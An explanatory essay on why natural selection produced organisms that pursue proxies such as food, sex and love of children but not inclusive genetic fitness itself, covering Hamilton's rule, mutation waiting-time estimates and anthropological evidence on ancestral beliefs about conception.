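# Why evolution did not make organisms care directly about their inclusive genetic fitness

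## What selection favours and what organisms want

Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they lead organisms to leave more copies of the underlying genes, and less common when they lead to fewer. Biologists use it to explain complex traits, from eyes and immune systems to brain circuits. An organism's *inclusive genetic fitness* is its overall effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives whose reproduction it helps or harms.

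Brains evolved under selection for inclusive genetic fitness, but no known animal pursues it as a goal. A squirrel wants nuts and somewhere safe to sleep. People want food, sex, warmth, friends, status, the company of their children, and music. None of these is inclusive genetic fitness, and nobody had that concept before the twentieth century. An engineer designing an animal to leave copies of its genes might well give it that single goal and let it work out when to eat. The puzzle is why selection on a single criterion produced animals that want many things but not fitness itself.

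### Counting copies

Until the 1960s, almost all mathematical models of selection counted only how a trait affected its bearer's own reproduction. They could explain why an animal cared for its own young, but not why it would care for another's. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that a gene for parental care spreads because each child has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of it, and that a full brother or sister has the same chance.

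Hamilton's measure starts with the offspring an individual raises to adulthood, subtracts those raised only because of others' help, and adds back any lost to others' harm. It then adds the extra offspring that relatives raise because of the individual, each weighted by the degree of relatedness. Suppose a woman raises three children, one of whom would have died without her brother's help, and she enables her brother to raise one more child than he otherwise would. Her inclusive fitness is 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. The philosopher Hannah Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), describes this as counting the offspring an organism causes rather than the offspring it has. Without the subtraction, the rescued child would count in full for the mother and again for the uncle.

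From this follows a simple condition, now known as Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a trait that costs its bearer something and benefits a relative when

*rb > c*

where *c* is the bearer's loss in offspring, *b* is the relative's gain in offspring and *r* is the relatedness between them. Suppose a woman gives up having one child, and the food and time she saves let her full sister raise three more children than she would have managed alone. Then *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and *r* = ½, so *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1. A gene variant that inclines its carriers to make this trade will spread.

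Counting copies of a rare variant carried by the woman shows why. The child she gives up would have had a one-half chance of inheriting it, so she loses half a copy on average. Her sister carries the variant with probability one-half, and each of the sister's children then inherits it with probability one-half, so each extra child adds a quarter of a copy on average. Three extra children add three quarters of a copy, which is more than the half lost. With only two, the gain and the loss would have balanced. If she had helped a half-sister (*r* = ¼) instead, the gain would have exceeded the loss only with more than four extra children, and for a first cousin, more than eight.

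Biologists still argue about Hamilton's rule. The philosopher of biology Jonathan Birch, writing for the London School of Economics, attributes much of the disagreement to the rule having several versions, which define *r*, *b* and *c* slightly differently. Some versions fail in nearly every case, while others hold in nearly every case. Critics such as Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson had in mind one of the versions that usually fail. The more general versions survive the criticism but give less causal detail. This dispute is about how best to account for selection, not about what animals want.

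Relatedness depends on shared *variation* within a breeding population, so describing it as "shared genes" is misleading. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of a human's genes. If total shared DNA were what counted, a person should give up a child to save a couple of chimpanzees. But where everyone carries the same version of a gene, kindness cannot make that version more common, because there is no other version for it to replace. Selection acts only on genes that differ between people. At those genes, full sisters are one-half related because any distinctive variant in one has an even chance of being in the other.

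Hamilton's algebra leads to the same conclusion by splitting every effect on another's reproduction into two parts. A fraction *r* goes to copies of the helper's own genes inherited from a common ancestor. The remaining 1 − *r* goes to other genes in the proportions already found in the population. This second part, which Hamilton called the diluting effect, can slow genetic change but can't alter its direction. A variant that makes its carrier feed strangers at random therefore gains nothing from the food they receive, and it reduces its carrier's own reproduction. Biologists have since widened the definition of *r* to cover any relevant genetic similarity between helper and recipient, whatever its cause, including the movement of genes between microbes (Birch and Okasha, 2015).

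### A process without foresight

Gene variants spread when their effects happen to leave more copies of them, without anyone calculating those effects. *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a male squirrel that eats a nut, burns some of the calories and stores the rest as fat, survives the winter on that fat, mates, and months later has offspring. The squirrel can't trace this chain of events as a biologist can, but it doesn't need to. Selection favoured an appetite for nuts because squirrels that had it actually left more young than squirrels that didn't.

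Selection therefore cannot be influenced by future conditions, a point Tooby and Cosmides (1990) emphasise in *The Past Explains the Present*. An organism's genes are fixed at conception, so nothing it encounters afterwards can have shaped them. If its behaviour still promotes reproduction, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter to its design. Selection still operates today, but it can only affect the design of later generations.

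Tooby and Cosmides's best example is incest avoidance. Inbreeding produces less healthy offspring, and for most of human history the children who grew up in close daily contact were usually siblings. Humans seem to have evolved a mechanism that uses this contact as a cue, so that several years of early intimacy dampen later sexual interest. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated boys and girls who grew up together in small groups from infancy showed a lack of sexual interest in one another as adults. Tooby and Cosmides call the mechanism "putatively" species-typical, so they do not treat it as settled. If they are right about it, early contact dampened these young people's interest even though they presumably knew who their brothers and sisters were. Someone weighing genetic consequences would not have lost interest in a healthy, unrelated and available partner.

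Their avoidance of each other therefore has two explanations. The evolutionary explanation is that ancestors with this aversion had healthier children than ancestors without it. The people themselves avoided each other because they did not find each other attractive. Biologists call the first kind of explanation ultimate and the second proximate. Both can be true at once because the first concerns a population over thousands of generations and the second concerns a person's motives at a particular time.

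People often confuse what selection favours with what organisms want. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that this habit comes from human skill at explaining other people's behaviour by attributing aims to them; they note that even physicists talk about what a muon wants to do. The confusion is harmless in most of biology, since nobody thinks a kidney has goals. But brains do contain goal-seeking parts, which can lead people to assume that the "goal" of evolution is among them. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, includes the point that parents' care for their children may exist for reasons of genetic fitness without those being the parents' own reasons. A father who sits up with a feverish daughter is worried about her, and a full evolutionary explanation of his worry would not show that he was worried about his alleles instead.

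### Organisms as executers of adaptations

An adaptation is an inherited trait that spread because of its past effects on reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides hold that organisms are best understood as executing their adaptations, and that it is a mistake to see them as maximising fitness. Yudkowsky used the slogan as the title of an essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, and illustrated it with the human taste for sugar and fat.

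He separates three things that a phrase like "the purpose of taste buds" blurs together. The cause of the taste for sweetness is a long line of ancestors who liked sweet things, ate ripe fruit when calories were scarce, and had children who inherited the liking. The body today contains a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of similar food. The consequence of having that sensor depends on the person's environment. Fifty thousand years ago it led people to eat fruit, but in a rich country today it leads them to eat ice cream, which may lead to ill health and fewer children. The sensor itself has not changed, and it contains no record of what it used to be good for.

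Yudkowsky adds that nobody with the deliberate goal of maximising fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is surely too strong, since one cookie does little harm and refusing it may offend a host. But such a person would at least consider how the cookie affected their fitness, and would want cookies less the more harmful they turned out to be, whereas ordinary people who learn that sugar is bad for them still find it delicious.

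A system can execute instructions and still maximise something. A chess program only executes instructions, but it makes sense to describe it as trying to win because it compares positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. It will give up its queen, which it usually protects, in the rare position where the sacrifice wins the game. The taste for sugar has no such check. Nothing in the body compares sweetness with reproductive success and reduces the pleasure when sweet food stops helping reproduction. Humans do choose actions by predicting their consequences, but they judge those consequences by pleasure and the other things they want.

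Biologists often write that organisms appear designed to maximise their inclusive fitness. Hamilton wrote in 1964 that in species that fit his model, each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". This means that behaviour will tend to look, from outside and in the conditions where it evolved, as though somebody had chosen it for its effect on gene copies. It leaves open what the organism wants, if it wants anything. Altruism in biology, for example, means only that an organism lowers its own fitness and others gain, so the term can apply even to a plant, which no one supposes has good intentions. One of Rubin's examples is a hybrid cotton plant. Two gene variants from its parent species interact so that the plant grows stunted and leaves no offspring, and the space it fails to occupy stays free for the parent species.

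Some behavioural scientists in the 1980s habitually treated people and animals as literally striving for fitness. Tooby and Cosmides wrote their paper against this habit. They open it with a passage in which Robin Dunbar derives the variety of social behaviour within a species from a single deep rule, such as maximising the number of offspring raised to maturity. They don't object to using that picture to build models, but they complain that their colleagues had begun to mistake it for a fact about minds.

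### What a direct goal would be

"Caring about reproduction" can mean several things, some closer than others to what selection favours. The furthest is wanting sex, a desire people can satisfy while using contraception to avoid conceiving. Wanting children is closer, but two may satisfy the wish as well as eight, and so may an adopted child. Wanting many surviving grandchildren is closer still, because it takes in the children's health and prospects as well as their number. But it leaves out other relatives. A woman who cared only about her grandchildren would refuse the trade with her sister described above, because she would have one fewer child and all the gain would go to nieces and nephews. Only someone whose goal was inclusive genetic fitness would accept the trade for the same reason that selection favours it.

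The goals also get harder to perceive in that order. An animal can feel that it is having sex and can see its young. Grandchildren arrive decades later, if at all. Inclusive genetic fitness is a weighted sum over offspring who would not otherwise have existed, which nobody has observed directly. An explanation of why organisms don't want inclusive genetic fitness may therefore fail to explain why they lack a strong desire for grandchildren.

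Yudkowsky describes a creature whose only goal is inclusive genetic fitness. It has sex only to reproduce, so it has no interest in sex with contraception. It eats because it believes food is necessary for reproduction, and doesn't care about the taste. If it learned that sweets harmed its chances of reproducing, it would stop eating them that day without a struggle. Older females look after their grandchildren for as long as they are useful, and kill themselves when illness makes them a net drain on the family's resources.

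Yudkowsky argues that this creature would eat even without hunger, as long as it knew that not eating leads to death and that the dead do not reproduce. This answers the common objection that it would starve. Likewise, he argues that it would explore without idle curiosity, even with no particular reason to expect a discovery, if it knew that exploring helps it reproduce on average. His reply establishes that the pure reproducer is a coherent design, but a demanding one, because knowledge has to replace every drive that is removed, and the creature has to have that knowledge in time to act on it.

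A mind has a *direct fitness goal* if it represents inclusive genetic fitness, as distinct from something that usually accompanies it, and values fitness for its own sake, even if it values other things too. A large family is not enough to show this goal, since a couple may have ten children out of love, piety or carelessness. The evidence has to come from choices in which pursuing fitness would lead to a different action than pursuing the things that usually accompany it.

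Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, suggests some revealing choices in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). One offer would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical reasoning module that serves reproduction better, and adjust your attractiveness to mates so that you lose nothing there. Another would kill you at once and use your atoms to build something that promotes your particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. A pure reproducer, who cared only about spreading its genes, would accept both offers enthusiastically, while most people would presumably refuse them. Soares also asks whether moving your children from biology to silicon, without their genomes, would destroy nearly everything you valued in them. The move would horrify a pure reproducer, but most people would presumably go on loving their children.

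These are thought experiments, and the answers are only as reliable as people's self-knowledge. They are also better at detecting a dominant goal than a weak one, because somebody who put a small value on spreading their genes, among many other things, would still refuse to die for it. Even so, it is hard to find anyone who even hesitates over the last offer. Whether some people now come closer to the goal in practice is a separate question. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* raises another, objecting that evolution was never aiming at fitness.

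Explanations for why organisms lack a direct fitness goal fall into two groups, and Yudkowsky's essay contains both. The first holds that the goal could not arise, or was very unlikely to. Mutation alters existing brains a piece at a time and cannot rebuild them around a new purpose; no ancestral mind had the concept of fitness; and genes may have had no way to attach value to a concept that each brain has to learn for itself. The second holds that the goal would not have been an advantage even if it had arisen. Biologists worked out only in the last century why favours to non-relatives or costly displays can raise reproductive success, and an animal that pursued fitness without this knowledge would have done worse than a rival that simply felt hungry, frightened or fond of its young. The two explanations could both be true, but they imply different outcomes for an imaginary ancestor born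 with a direct fitness goal fully formed. Her descendants should have multiplied until everyone had the goal if the only obstacle was getting it into a brain, whereas her line would have died out if the goal was a bad guide to begin with.

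## Why mutation was unlikely to produce the goal

Selection can spread a gene variant only if an organism already carries it, can pass it on, and reproduces more successfully because of it. If a variant would help only in combination with a second one, selection cannot favor it for that benefit while the second is missing. The taste for sugar spread because it helped one ancestor after another. A direct fitness goal would have needed a similar history, starting with a partial version that already helped its carrier.

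### The parts of a working goal

A mind that pursued inclusive genetic fitness would need at least four things:

- a representation of fitness, as distinct from a representation of its children or its mate
- a value attached to that representation, so that a predicted gain in fitness attracts it
- planning that uses this value to choose between actions
- knowledge of what serves fitness, for example that fat eaten in autumn helps a person survive until spring

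Planning is useful without the other three. A hunter who can predict where the deer will go eats better, whatever he ultimately wants. Much of the knowledge is also useful on its own, since anyone who dislikes stomach aches benefits from knowing which berries are poisonous.

The representation and the value are harder to explain because each seems to need the other. A woman born with a concept of genetic fitness, but no desire attached to it, would have behaved much like a sister who lacked the concept. A mutation that strengthened her reward circuitry without supplying the concept would have attached the reward to something her brain already detected, such as a baby's face. That might well have spread, but it would have been one more drive aimed at a proxy. (Whether an ancestral mind could have formed the concept, and whether genes could have attached value to it, are separate difficulties.)

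Even a mutant with both would not have known how to pursue her goal. Yudkowsky considers a design that avoids this problem, in which the concept is inborn along with a set of explicit strategies, such as eating fatty food. But genes would also have to specify each strategy, and a strategy that matters only to a mind pursuing fitness would do nothing until that goal existed.

People who call a part useless on its own have often been wrong. The biochemist Michael Behe, who defends intelligent design, argued that the blood-clotting system needs all its parts to work. The biologist Ken Miller replied in *Ken Miller's Guest Post, Part Two* (2009) that jawless fish live without at least five of them. A concept of one's descendants could likewise have been useful before it became part of the goal, perhaps for deciding who should inherit livestock. The list of parts is a reason to think the goal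 was hard to assemble, but not proof that no path existed.

### The wait for one mutation

Even a single helpful mutation can take a long time to appear and spread in a small population. Geneticists often model human ancestry with an *effective population size* of 10,000. This is the size of an idealised population in which gene frequencies would fluctuate by chance as much as they did in the real population, which was usually larger. People have two copies of most of their DNA, so 10,000 people carry 20,000 copies of a given site (a single letter of the DNA sequence).

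*Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* (Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues, 2025) estimates 1.17 new single-letter mutations per 100 million sites per generation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.27), based on the sequenced genomes of a 28-member family. *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice* reports an average of 1.2 for human families. At the latter rate, a given site mutates somewhere in the population about once every 4,200 generations.

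Most new mutations soon disappear, even helpful ones. The first carrier may die childless, or have two children and pass the mutation to neither. Haldane's formula, a rule of thumb, puts the chance that a helpful mutation eventually spreads to everyone at about 2*s*, where *s* is the carriers' advantage in number of offspring. If carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than other people, *s* is 0.01 and the chance is about 2 per cent. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models*, in which the chance also depends on how much the number of offspring varies between individuals. Computer simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* introduced a single mutant into a population of 250,000, and the results matched the 2*s* rule when *s* was small.

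The mutation therefore has to appear about fifty times, on average, before one copy succeeds. With *N* for the effective population size and *μ* for the mutation rate, the average wait is

1 / (2*N* × *μ* × 2*s*) = 1 / (20,000 × 0.000000012 × 0.02) ≈ 208,000 generations.

At 25 years per generation, the wait is 5.2 million years. The mutation's spread adds only a couple of thousand generations. But the mutation rate includes changes to any of the other three DNA letters, so if only one of them is helpful, the wait is three times as long.

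The wait is inversely proportional to both the effective population size and the advantage. An effective population of a million would reduce it to about 2,100 generations. A 5 per cent advantage in the original population of 10,000 would reduce it to about 42,000 generations.

### When the first mutation does nothing by itself

*Waiting for two mutations* (Durrett and Schmidt, 2008) calculates how long a population waits for a pair of mutations when the first has no effect on reproduction. Until the second appears, the number of people carrying the first changes at random and is as likely to rise as to fall. It usually reaches zero quite soon, and the probability that it reaches *k* before falling to zero is 1/*k*.

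Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for the chances of the first and second mutations in each newly copied genome. If the carriers of the first mutation reach about 1/√*u*₂ in number, they will usually persist long enough for one of them to acquire the second. The probability of getting that far is √*u*₂. Since 2*Nu*₁ new copies of the first mutation appear per generation, the average wait is

1 / (2*N* × *u*₁ × √*u*₂).

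The square root makes the wait far shorter. Durrett and Schmidt (2009), in *Reply to Michael Behe*, point out that Behe had treated the two mutations as though they must occur at almost the same time. That assumption would replace √*u*₂ in the formula with *u*₂, which, with their figures for humans, would make the estimated wait about 17,000 times too long.

Durrett and Schmidt's example involves proteins that turn genes on or off by attaching to short stretches of DNA. The first mutation damages one attachment site, and the second creates another nearby. Any change to any of ten letters damages the first site, so they set *u*₁ at 1 in 10 million. The second mutation must change one particular letter to one particular alternative, so *u*₂ is about 1 in 300 million. For an effective population of 10,000, the formula predicts a wait of 8.66 million generations, or 216 million years.

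The human population is slightly too small for the formula to be accurate, because the first mutation sometimes spreads to everyone by chance before the second appears. Durrett and Schmidt therefore simulated the process 10,000 times, and it took an average of 6.46 million generations, or 162 million years. For fruit flies, with an effective population of 2.5 million and ten generations a year, the formula gives less than 3,500 years.

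The 6.46 million figure is not directly comparable with the 208,000 generations for one mutation, because Durrett and Schmidt stop counting when the first person carries both mutations, before the pair has spread, and because their first mutation can occur at any of ten letters. A fair comparison gives each mutation the same rate as in the one-mutation example and the pair the same 1 per cent advantage. Durrett and Schmidt's result for small populations then applies, and the first mutation usually has to spread to everyone by luck. New copies appear 2*Nμ* times per generation and each has a 1 in 2*N* chance of spreading to everyone, so the population size cancels out and the average wait for this step is 1/*μ*, or about 83 million generations. The second step takes another 208,000. Adding one step that gives no advantage by itself therefore makes the total wait about 400 times as long, or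 roughly two billion years.

*The waiting time for m mutations* (2008) extends this kind of calculation to any number of steps, again assuming that carriers of an incomplete set have no advantage. In many biological models, these carriers do have an advantage, so their numbers can increase rapidly. For something as complex as a goal, whether an incomplete set helps probably matters more than the exact number of mutations, because a long sequence can evolve if each change helps, while even two changes can take longer than animals have existed if the first has no effect.

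### What these figures leave out

Nobody knows which mutations, or how many, would produce a direct fitness goal, so nobody can calculate how long it would take to arise. The figures above are for mutations specified in advance, but several different changes may produce the same useful trait.

Durrett and Schmidt estimate how long it takes for a new eight-letter protein attachment site to appear in a stretch of 1,000 DNA letters in humans. If the protein needs an exact match, the average wait is 650 million years when nothing in the stretch comes within one letter of it, and 375,000 years when something does. If the protein tolerates one wrong letter, as real proteins often do, the wait falls to about 60,000 years.

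These estimates are rough in other ways. In an earlier paper, *Waiting for regulatory sequences to appear* (2007), Durrett and Schmidt warn that two further considerations could each change their answer by a factor of 100, one lengthening the wait and the other shortening it. The wait could lengthen from 60,000 years to 6 million because a new mutation may have to arise more than 100 times before it spreads.

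Biologists have also reconstructed real paths that required two changes. National Geographic's *The Final Adventures of the Blind Locksmith* describes a hormone receptor that lost its response to aldosterone but still responds to cortisol. One of the two mutations, tested on its own, weakened the receptor's response to all three hormones it could detect. The other weakened two responses but left the third strong, and once it was in place, the first mutation raised the response to cortisol to its modern level. The likely path therefore depended on the order of the changes. Joe Thornton, who worked on the receptor, writes in National Geographic's *The Blind Locksmith Continued* that evolution can readily follow paths through neutral steps and, under some conditions, can follow less likely paths through slightly harmful steps in reasonable time.

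A more serious limitation is that selection can often change a trait without a new mutation. Behavioural tendencies such as fearfulness generally depend on many genes, each with a small effect, and most populations already contain different versions of these genes. Plant and animal breeders rely on this variation. They estimate *R*, the change in a trait's average over one generation, with the formula *R* = *h*²*S*. Here *S* is how far the average of the chosen parents differs from the population average, and *h*² is the fraction of the variation in the trait that reliably passes from parents to offspring.

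Suppose, for illustration, that *h*² for the desire to have children is 0.3, and that parents, counted once for each child, score 0.2 standard deviations above average on this desire. The average then rises by 0.06 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in about 17 generations (roughly 400 years), without any new mutations. But the formula only applies to traits that already vary between people, as the desire for children does. No one is known to have had even a weak direct fitness goal in ancestral times.

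### Planning was added to older rewards

Yudkowsky puts more weight on the order in which the parts of the mind evolved. He argues that animals learned from reward signals for millions of years before any of our ancestors could reason widely about consequences. Genes caused the brain to produce such a signal when the animal ate fat, for example, and the animal learned which prey was tastiest.

Planning evolved after the reward system, which already gave planners a way to tell good predicted outcomes from bad ones. An ancestor who could think one step ahead about how to reach fruit got more fruit, and one who could think two steps ahead probably got even more. Each small improvement in planning could therefore help immediately, even though the planner had no concept of fitness. Yudkowsky calls adding planning to the existing reward system a relatively simple hack, far simpler than building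 a fitness maximiser from scratch.

He contrasts this with what a human engineer would have done after inventing a planner. The engineer would have turned everything the old rewards implied into explicit statements, such as "fatty foods and sex usually improve your inclusive fitness", and then discarded the rewards. Programmers, who call this refactoring, can take a program apart because it doesn't have to run while they work on it, but every human ancestor had to survive and reproduce. A child whose hunger faded before she could reason reliably about food would have been in serious danger, however good the finished design.

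Yudkowsky cites no evidence for this order of events, but it is plausible because even insects learn from rewards, while planning far ahead seems much rarer among animals.

The vertebrate eye, which he mentions in passing, shows the same pattern. Its light-sensitive cells lie at the back of the retina, behind the nerve cells that process their signals. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have the light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot.

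Turning a vertebrate retina around would require coordinated changes to its growth, its connections to the brain and its blood supply, and an animal with only some of those changes would probably see worse. Selection has instead produced local improvements. At the centre of the human retina, where vision is sharpest, the nerve cells that would otherwise cover the light-sensitive cells are shifted to the side, so light reaches them more directly. Biologists disagree about how bad the arrangement is, since it keeps the light-sensitive cells next to the tissue that nourishes them. But the arrangement has lasted through hundreds of millions of years of changes to the eye.

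### Could the goal have evolved gradually?

The comparison with the retina explains why hunger and sexual desire survived the arrival of planning, but not why people don't also have a direct fitness goal. A mind can have such a goal and still enjoy food, so evolution could have added a faint wish to spread one's genes without removing the older rewards, much as it added planning. To explain why this wish is absent, Yudkowsky's argument must be combined with the earlier point that a concept of fitness and a value attached to it do little without each other.

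The argument also allows an existing desire to grow stronger. In the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Shoshannah Tekofsky says she knows people who base all their major life decisions on how many children they will have and how well those children will do. Another commenter, tailcalled, agrees that such people are a small minority but expects them to predominate in the long run, because people differ in how strongly they pursue reproduction and those who pursue it most pass on more genes. By the formula *R* = *h*²*S*, this change could happen as quickly as tailcalled expects if the differences are partly inherited.

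If this could happen so quickly, it is puzzling that it had not already happened. A shortage of mutations can't be the reason if people already varied in how much they wanted children. Perhaps, before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex and loved the babies that resulted had children whether or not they planned to, so a stronger wish for children made little difference to how many they had.

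Wanting children more strongly also differs from wanting inclusive genetic fitness. A parent of twelve may care no more about their children's genomes than a parent of two. Turning the first desire into the second would take a further change, and selection could favour that change only in situations where the two desires lead to different actions. If people already love their nieces and nephews, and mostly raise their own children, those situations may be rare and the advantage tiny. With an advantage of 0.01 per cent, the wait for a single mutation in the earlier example rises from 208,000 generations to about 21 million.

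Yudkowsky does not claim that the goal could never evolve. He suggests that another billion years of natural selection might produce it.

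## Why the goal needs a concept that ancestral minds lacked

Selection can fairly quickly strengthen a desire that people already feel to different degrees, such as hunger. It had no such starting point for inclusive genetic fitness, because nobody's brain registered it. The argument from the missing concept goes like this:

1. A mind can value fitness for its own sake only if it represents fitness.
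2. No ancestral mind represented fitness.
3. A mutation that would have strengthened this value in a mind with the concept therefore changed nothing that its ancestral carriers did.
4. Selection favours mutations for their effects, so it could not favour this one.

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an essay mainly about training AI systems, describes the problem as a missing knob. Inherited differences in how much people like sugar act as a knob that selection can turn up or down. According to the essay, the genome had no compact knob for valuing genetic fitness, because humans in the ancestral environment did not know what genetic fitness was.

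This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that no ancestral mind represented fitness. Ancestral minds plainly didn't have Hamilton's formula. But people recognised water long before they had chemistry, and they might also have had a rough idea of fitness that was good enough for selection to work on.

### How people arrived at the concept

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) supplied the idea that inherited differences in survival and reproduction change a population over time. Before that, nobody had a good reason to single out reproduction as what teeth, fear and parental love have in common. But Darwin did not know how inheritance works. In 1866, Gregor Mendel concluded from crosses between pea plants that each parent has two separate units for a trait and passes one of them to each offspring. The one-half in Hamilton's rule comes from this passing on of one unit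 out of two. Biologists mostly ignored Mendel's work until 1900, and Hamilton added the weighting of relatives in 1964.

Only about two and a half generations have passed since then. If people who took Hamilton's idea to heart had immediately begun having larger families, and the inclination to do so had risen at the earlier illustrative rate of 0.06 standard deviations per generation, the total increase so far would be 0.15 standard deviations, which few people would notice.

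Rougher versions of the idea may be much older. Hiatt (1996), in *Conception and misconception*, discusses a verb in Dyirbal, an Aboriginal language of north Queensland, that means roughly "to beget". Its subject is normally the child's father, but it can also be the father's brother or sister. Hiatt found a similar verb in Gidjingali, a language of northern Arnhem Land. He suggests that both verbs may refer to passing on an essence that brothers and sisters share, and that every person receives partly from the father and partly from the mother. Such a concept would be closer to genetics than to physiology. This is a conjecture about two languages, and it doesn't specify what fraction of the essence relatives share. Still, a woman who thought this way could have seen her brother's children as carrying something of hers without knowing any genetics.

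### Whether other animals know that sex leads to birth

A mind that does not connect sex with birth cannot plan to have children, let alone to spread its genes. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Do animals know that sex makes babies?*, the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth looked for earlier work on whether animals make this connection and found none. Her own argument that they don't, in Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come From*, is therefore indirect.

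Dunsworth relies partly on experiments by the primatologist Daniel Povinelli. Some of his chimpanzees learned to sort objects by the effort it took to lift them, but did no better than chance when they had to sort them without lifting them first. She concludes that they responded to the effort without thinking about weight as an unseen cause. Impregnation is also an unseen cause. Even an ape that worked out that mating causes pregnancy could not tell the others, so each would have to discover it alone. The delay between mating and birth is another obstacle. Apes save tools for later use, but only for hours or a few days, and their pregnancies last nearly as long as human ones.

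The anthropologist Barbara King agrees that animals don't know where babies come from, but disputes the claim about abstract thought. In WPSU's *Can Animals Think Abstractly?* (2016), she points to chimpanzees that spit water into a tube to float a peanut within reach, and to wild vervet monkeys that seem to sort social relationships into types. Dunsworth replied that innovation need not involve abstract reasoning, and that people overestimate how much of their own behaviour does. Neither has a test that bears directly on reproduction. But the delay between mating and birth would be a problem even for an ape that could reason abstractly. Adult females generally mate whether or not they conceive, so an ape has little chance to notice what happens to a female who never mates.

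Animals can behave as if they understood reproduction without understanding it. A male gorilla that takes over a group may kill the infants his predecessor fathered. Nursing suppresses ovulation, so a mother who loses her infant becomes fertile again sooner, and the new male may father her next one. Males that do this can leave more offspring, so the behaviour can persist even though no gorilla understands why it works. Dunsworth argues that apes who did understand reproduction would behave quite differently. For example, males that wanted offspring might stay with a female until she gave birth, and parents might take an interest in whom their grown offspring mated with. The absence of such behaviour is weaker evidence that apes don't understand reproduction than it seems, because apes that did understand would behave this way only if they also wanted offspring. An ape that knew the facts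 but only wanted sex would behave much as apes do now.

### What people have believed about conception

Humans can tell each other that sex causes pregnancy, but anthropologists argued for most of the twentieth century about whether all peoples knew this. In 1899 Baldwin Spencer and Frank Gillen reported that the Aranda people of central Australia did not regard a child as the direct result of intercourse. According to their report, the Aranda believed that sex only prepared the woman, and that a spirit child then entered her from a nearby rock, tree or waterhole. James Frazer took this for ignorance surviving from the earliest times. Bronisław Malinowski later reported similar beliefs from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. If these reports were right, ancestral humans could have lacked this knowledge for a very long time.

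Later fieldworkers found reasons to doubt them. Hiatt recounts that Lloyd Warner spent his first trip to Arnhem Land convinced that the Murngin people had no idea how conception worked, because men told him that their children had come to them as spirits in dreams. On his second trip he asked several old men what semen was for. They looked at him in disbelief and said that it "was what made babies". They had talked about spirits because spirits interested them more. Donald Thomson found women on Cape York using plants as contraceptives, which they believed kept semen out. Among the Walbiri, the older men told Mervyn Meggitt that the entry of the spirit mattered more than copulation, while the women told his wife that copulation and menstrual blood were what mattered and that the spirit only gave the child its identity.

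Theory also influenced the early reports. *Metaphor in Comparative Studies, Or, The Folklore of Anthropology* (Vaz da Silva, 2021) describes how Gillen worked from questions that Spencer sent him, and how Spencer was guided largely by Frazer. Carl Strehlow, a missionary in the same region who did not share Frazer's theory, learned that the old men knew about the role of sex in reproduction but kept it from the women and the young men. He also reported that everyone knew about its role in animals.

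Malinowski's own notes contain similar evidence. Trobrianders told him that a girl who had never had intercourse could not have a child. When he asked about pigs, one man replied that they copulate and the female soon gives birth. Malinowski decided that intercourse only opened the way for the spirit, although he had also recorded the prevailing belief that spirits enter through the head. Trobrianders also insisted that children look like their fathers and never like their mothers. Vaz da Silva argues that this belief makes sense if they thought the father's semen shaped the child's face.

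In the 1960s Edmund Leach argued that such denials were religious doctrine, like the Christian belief in the Virgin Birth, which does not show that Christians are ignorant about sex. Melford Spiro replied that Leach had read the Australian evidence selectively, and that some of these beliefs were sincere attempts to explain a process whose cause people did not know. According to the anthropologist Carol Delaney, the dispute ran in the journal *Man* from 1967 to 1975.

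Some of the reports of ignorance are hard to explain away. W. E. H. Stanner visited the Murinbata of northern Australia in 1935, within months of the first missionaries' arrival, and reported that they believed sex played no part in conception, except that a woman had to have lost her virginity. Women in the East Kimberley told Phyllis Kaberry that semen had nothing to do with forming a child. New interviews may not settle what earlier generations believed. *Malinowski as ancestor* discusses recent fieldwork in which Trobrianders no longer professed the belief in rebirth that Malinowski had described.

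The evidence suggests that most societies connected sex with pregnancy in some way, while many correctly held that sex alone was not enough. Lauriston Sharp, who lived for almost three years with the Yir-Yiront of Cape York, pointed out that all the women there had sex but not all of them had babies. European scientists were also slow to work out the details. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, credits the eighteenth-century priest Lazzaro Spallanzani with first showing that a male contribution is necessary. He dressed male frogs in pants that let them mate but kept their semen from the eggs, and no young resulted. When he put the collected semen on eggs, they developed.

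Ancestral people could therefore probably want children and know roughly how to have them, though nobody knows how many thousands of years ago this began. This is much more than an ape can do, but it is still well short of representing inclusive genetic fitness.

### Knowing what leads to reproductive success

A person can understand a goal clearly and want it badly but still fail to achieve it, as alchemists did when they tried to make gold. Yudkowsky argues that an agent trying to maximise its inclusive fitness would "fall flat on its face" without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success. His examples include reciprocal altruism (helping someone who is likely to return the favour) and costly signalling (proving a quality through a display that is too hard to fake).

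Suppose a hunter who cares only about his genes kills a deer too big for his family to finish. If he doesn't understand reciprocity, giving meat to unrelated neighbours will seem wasteful, so he keeps it until it rots. A month later he catches nothing, and nobody feeds his children. A neighbour who has never thought about his genes shares his meat because he likes his friends and would be ashamed to seem mean, and his children eat in both months. The first hunter would also struggle to avoid disease, since nobody knew about germs. Without disgust to warn him, he might well eat the rotten meat.

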